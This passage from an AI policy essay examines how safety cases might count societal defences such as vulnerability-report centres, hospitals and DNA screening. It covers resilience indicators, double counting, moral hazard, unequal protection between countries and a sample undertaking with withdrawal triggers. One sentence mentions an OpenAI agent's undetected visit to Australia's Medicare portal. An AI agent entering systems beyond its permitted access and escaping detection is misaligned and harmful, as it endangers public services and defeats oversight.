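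*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) is more optimistic about the incentives. It argues that accidents will reduce the gains from AI, so a company or country that handles them well could overtake one that adopted AI first. If an early adopter gains 100 units and loses 60 to accidents, a later one that gains 80 and loses 20 ends up ahead. This gives a company a good reason to protect itself and its customers, but a weaker reason to protect a stranger's water supply, and many resilience claims are about protection of that second kind.

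A trial assessment of Microsoft fits that pattern. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* checked 21 of the company's public documents against 16 indicators of how it affects society's resilience to AI agents. Microsoft did best where resilience measures matched its products, such as identity controls for agents and defensive security tools. Coverage was weaker for commitments that could cost it money, including emergency shutdowns, public incident reports and remedies for people its agents harm. Its guidance also left much of the work of using agents safely to customers.

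The trial covered only what Microsoft had published, so it can't show what the company does in private. But the paper also objects that talk of "resilience" can shift responsibility onto the people told to adapt, and that objection applies well beyond Microsoft.

### Measuring how much a society can cope with

Even a developer willing to pay would need to know which defences are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well resilience measures work against harms from AI, and says that many of them are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. One attempt at measurement comes from Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They divide what they want to measure into three parts:

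- Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on online services.
- Coping capacity is what a society can use immediately after a shock, including emergency services and drug stockpiles.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or requiring DNA companies to screen orders.

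Assessors cannot observe any of these directly, so they pick indicators for each. Hospital beds per person might indicate health-system capacity, and the share of computers with current patches might indicate the ability to cope with cyberattacks. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological attacks. An international index ranked Australia second for disease surveillance and reporting. But the country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in other rich countries, and did not require companies to screen DNA orders. In 2024, only 15% of government bodies met the cybersecurity practices required of them. The OpenAI agent's undetected visit to the Medicare portal two years later is consistent with the 15% figure, although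 one break-in can't validate an index.

The trial produced no overall score. Gandhi and colleagues had no comparable results for other countries and had not defined how much resilience would be enough, so they couldn't judge whether Australia was ready. Some of the data were also old or unusual. One entry is a B-minus that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave to Australia's health plan for chemical and biological incidents, and an AI developer should be wary of citing a defence that an AI model has graded.

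To lower the damage term in a safety case's risk estimate, a developer also needs to know how much harm society's response would prevent, which the framework leaves out. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, but decided that this would be too hard to put into practice. Two more hospital beds per 1,000 people would presumably save lives in an epidemic, but the indicator doesn't show how many.

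For now, the framework is more useful for rejecting claims about societal defences than for accepting them. For example, a reviewer could use the Australian results to reject a claim that all DNA suppliers there must screen orders. Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers could set stricter refusal rules where a country's cyber resilience is low, which requires only a rough ranking of countries.

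### Three safety cases that rely on the same defence

Capacity that is adequate for one developer may be inadequate for several. Suppose a national centre can handle 1,000 urgent vulnerability reports a month, and three developers each release a model that they expect to generate 600. A reviewer who read each safety case separately would find no mistake, because 600 is less than 1,000. But together the models generate 1,800 reports a month, so all three safety cases fail. The backlog grows by 800 reports a month and reaches 2,400 after three months, which would take the centre more than two months to clear even if no new reports came in.

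The claims are consistent only if

$$\sum_i c_i \le C - b$$

where $c_i$ is the capacity that developer $i$ counts on, $C$ is the centre's total capacity and $b$ is the work it already has. If other people send the centre 400 reports a month, a single developer uses up everything that is left.

Similar models may find many of the same flaws, which might ease the problem. If half of the 1,800 reports were duplicates, only 900 would need a full review. But somebody would have to identify the duplicates, and the centre would avoid most of that work only if the developers compared their findings before sending them.

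A tenfold expansion of the kind Anthropic wants would raise capacity to 10,000 reports a month and solve the problem in this example. But other developers might then each assume capacity for several thousand reports, and the same capacity could still be counted more than once because nobody adds up the claims.

Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public authority that would keep a library of possible crises. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for these crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans before a crisis. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set for acting were met.

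Such a registry would reveal the three claims on one centre, provided the filings included numbers. Mengesha thinks transparency may greatly improve coordination, even without legal commitments. But it would probably only partly solve double counting, because somebody would still have to decide which developer gets the 1,000 places.

Some overlaps would be harder to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Two safety cases could likewise name different hospitals that depend on the same supplier of antibiotics.

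Shared defences are also hard to fund. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could pay into a common pot to prevent a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate. AI companies deciding how much to give a shared centre would face the same uncertainty, because none of them knows how many reports the next generation of models will produce.

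### Moral hazard

A developer that gets credit for a public defence has less reason to improve its own safeguards, which economists call moral hazard. The nuclear approach of making a company meet its safety threshold without outside defences largely prevents this, but it can direct money away from the defences that would save the most lives. Suppose $10 million spent on a classifier would prevent 100 expected deaths, and the same money spent on DNA screening would prevent 300. A company that gets credit only for the classifier will buy the classifier. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring contributions to screening as a separate condition of release, so that the money adds to the company's safeguards without replacing them.

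Another approach is to charge developers for any part of the centre's capacity that they count in a safety case, so that they no longer benefit without contributing. But companies may come to see the fee as the price of permission to release riskier models. The fee also does nothing for safety if the government cuts the centre's budget by the same amount, so it has to pay for additional capacity. And a centre that depends on one company's money may be reluctant to admit that it can't cope. The pooled funding that Anthropic suggests for evaluators would help here too.

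Liability can discourage companies from disclosing the defences they rely on. If naming a hospital in a safety case helps victims prove that the company foresaw the harm, the company's lawyers may advise leaving the hospital out. The estimate of how many people an attack would kill would still depend on the hospital's care, but readers could not see that. To prevent this, regulators could require every safety case to state the standard of medical care and software maintenance behind its damage figures, whether or not the company asks for credit for those defences.

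### Countries with weaker defences

A single worldwide estimate can hide the fact that some people have no protection. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts against each of two countries, and each attempt does one unit of harm unless it is stopped. The first country installs a defence that stops 90% of attempts, and the second has none. Total harm falls from 200 units to 110, a reduction of 45%, but all of the benefit goes to the first country.

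The second country may even become worse off. If half of the attackers who would have targeted the first country target the second instead, the harm is 5 units in the first and 150 in the second, or 155 in total. A developer who assumed that attackers would not switch countries would therefore estimate twice the true benefit.

Some defences spread easily between countries. A software patch works as well in a poor country as in a rich one once it is installed, and a government can copy a DNA screening requirement. Hospitals and disease surveillance are harder to copy because they need trained staff, reliable electricity and a public that trusts the authorities. A poor country could buy protection from abroad, but it would then depend on the seller to keep providing that protection.

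Withholding AI models from these countries would be a bad solution. An attacker elsewhere could still reach their power grids and banks, while the countries' own defenders would lose a useful tool. Withholding the models would also deny people the ordinary benefits of AI because their governments are poor.

A better approach is to make separate estimates for countries with strong and weak defences, and to give no credit for a defence in countries that lack it. If a developer's own safeguards are enough to meet its threshold using damage figures for a weakly defended country, it is not relying on any country's hospitals being better than they are. If they are not enough, the developer could pay for defences in the countries where it sells the model, preferably through local organisations that can maintain them. Separate estimates are not enough for an epidemic, because an outbreak that spreads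 unchecked in one country will reach others.

### What a workable undertaking would contain

The vulnerability centre shows what a developer could sign before counting an outside defence. All the figures here are illustrative.

- **Owner.** The head of the centre signs the agreement and reserves capacity for 250 of the developer's urgent reports a month, each to be handled within seven days.
- **Funding.** If a report takes one working day, 250 a month need about 12 full-time analysts. At $200,000 each, that is $2.4 million a year, which the developer pays in advance for new staff.
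- **Tests.** Every three months, an outside body sends the centre 50 realistic reports without warning. The centre passes if it handles 95% of them in time.
- **Expiry date.** The agreement ends after a year. The developer stops counting the centre unless it has passed a recent test and both sides renew.
- **Withdrawal trigger.** If the centre fails a test, loses its funding or warns that it can't keep up, the developer has 14 days to show that the risk is acceptable without it. Otherwise it switches off the model's ability to find software flaws, or withdraws the whole model if it can't separate that ability from the rest.

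The yearly cost is more than the entire Microsoft and OpenAI fund, but less than 0.5% of the revenue of any company that SB 53 treats as a large developer.

The deadlines in the agreement determine how long the model could be available without the defence. If the centre stops working properly the day after it passes a test, nobody may find out for another 90 days. With seven more days for the next test and 14 for the developer's response, the gap could last 111 days. Monthly tests would reduce this to 51. Requiring the centre to report its own problems within two days would reduce it to 16, but only for problems that it notices. Even 16 days is too long for an attack that an AI agent can carry out in an afternoon, so the safety case would have to include the risk during that gap.

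The developer shouldn't decide whether the trigger has been met, because it loses money if it has. An independent evaluator or a regulator could decide instead, and a bond of the kind Mengesha describes would make delay expensive. A company covered by SB 53 could also put the undertaking in its published framework, which would make ignoring it a violation of state law.

The agreement should also settle who is liable to whom. If the centre misses its deadlines, it could owe the developer a refund. But it should not have to take over the developer's liability to people harmed by an attack. Few public bodies would sign on those terms, and the developer chose to release the model.

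This kind of undertaking can't cover every defence. A developer that publishes its model's weights can pay for analysts and tests, but it can't withdraw the copies. A government is unlikely to promise an AI company that it will never close a vaccine programme, and it may close one with less warning than the county that refused to plan for Shoreham gave.
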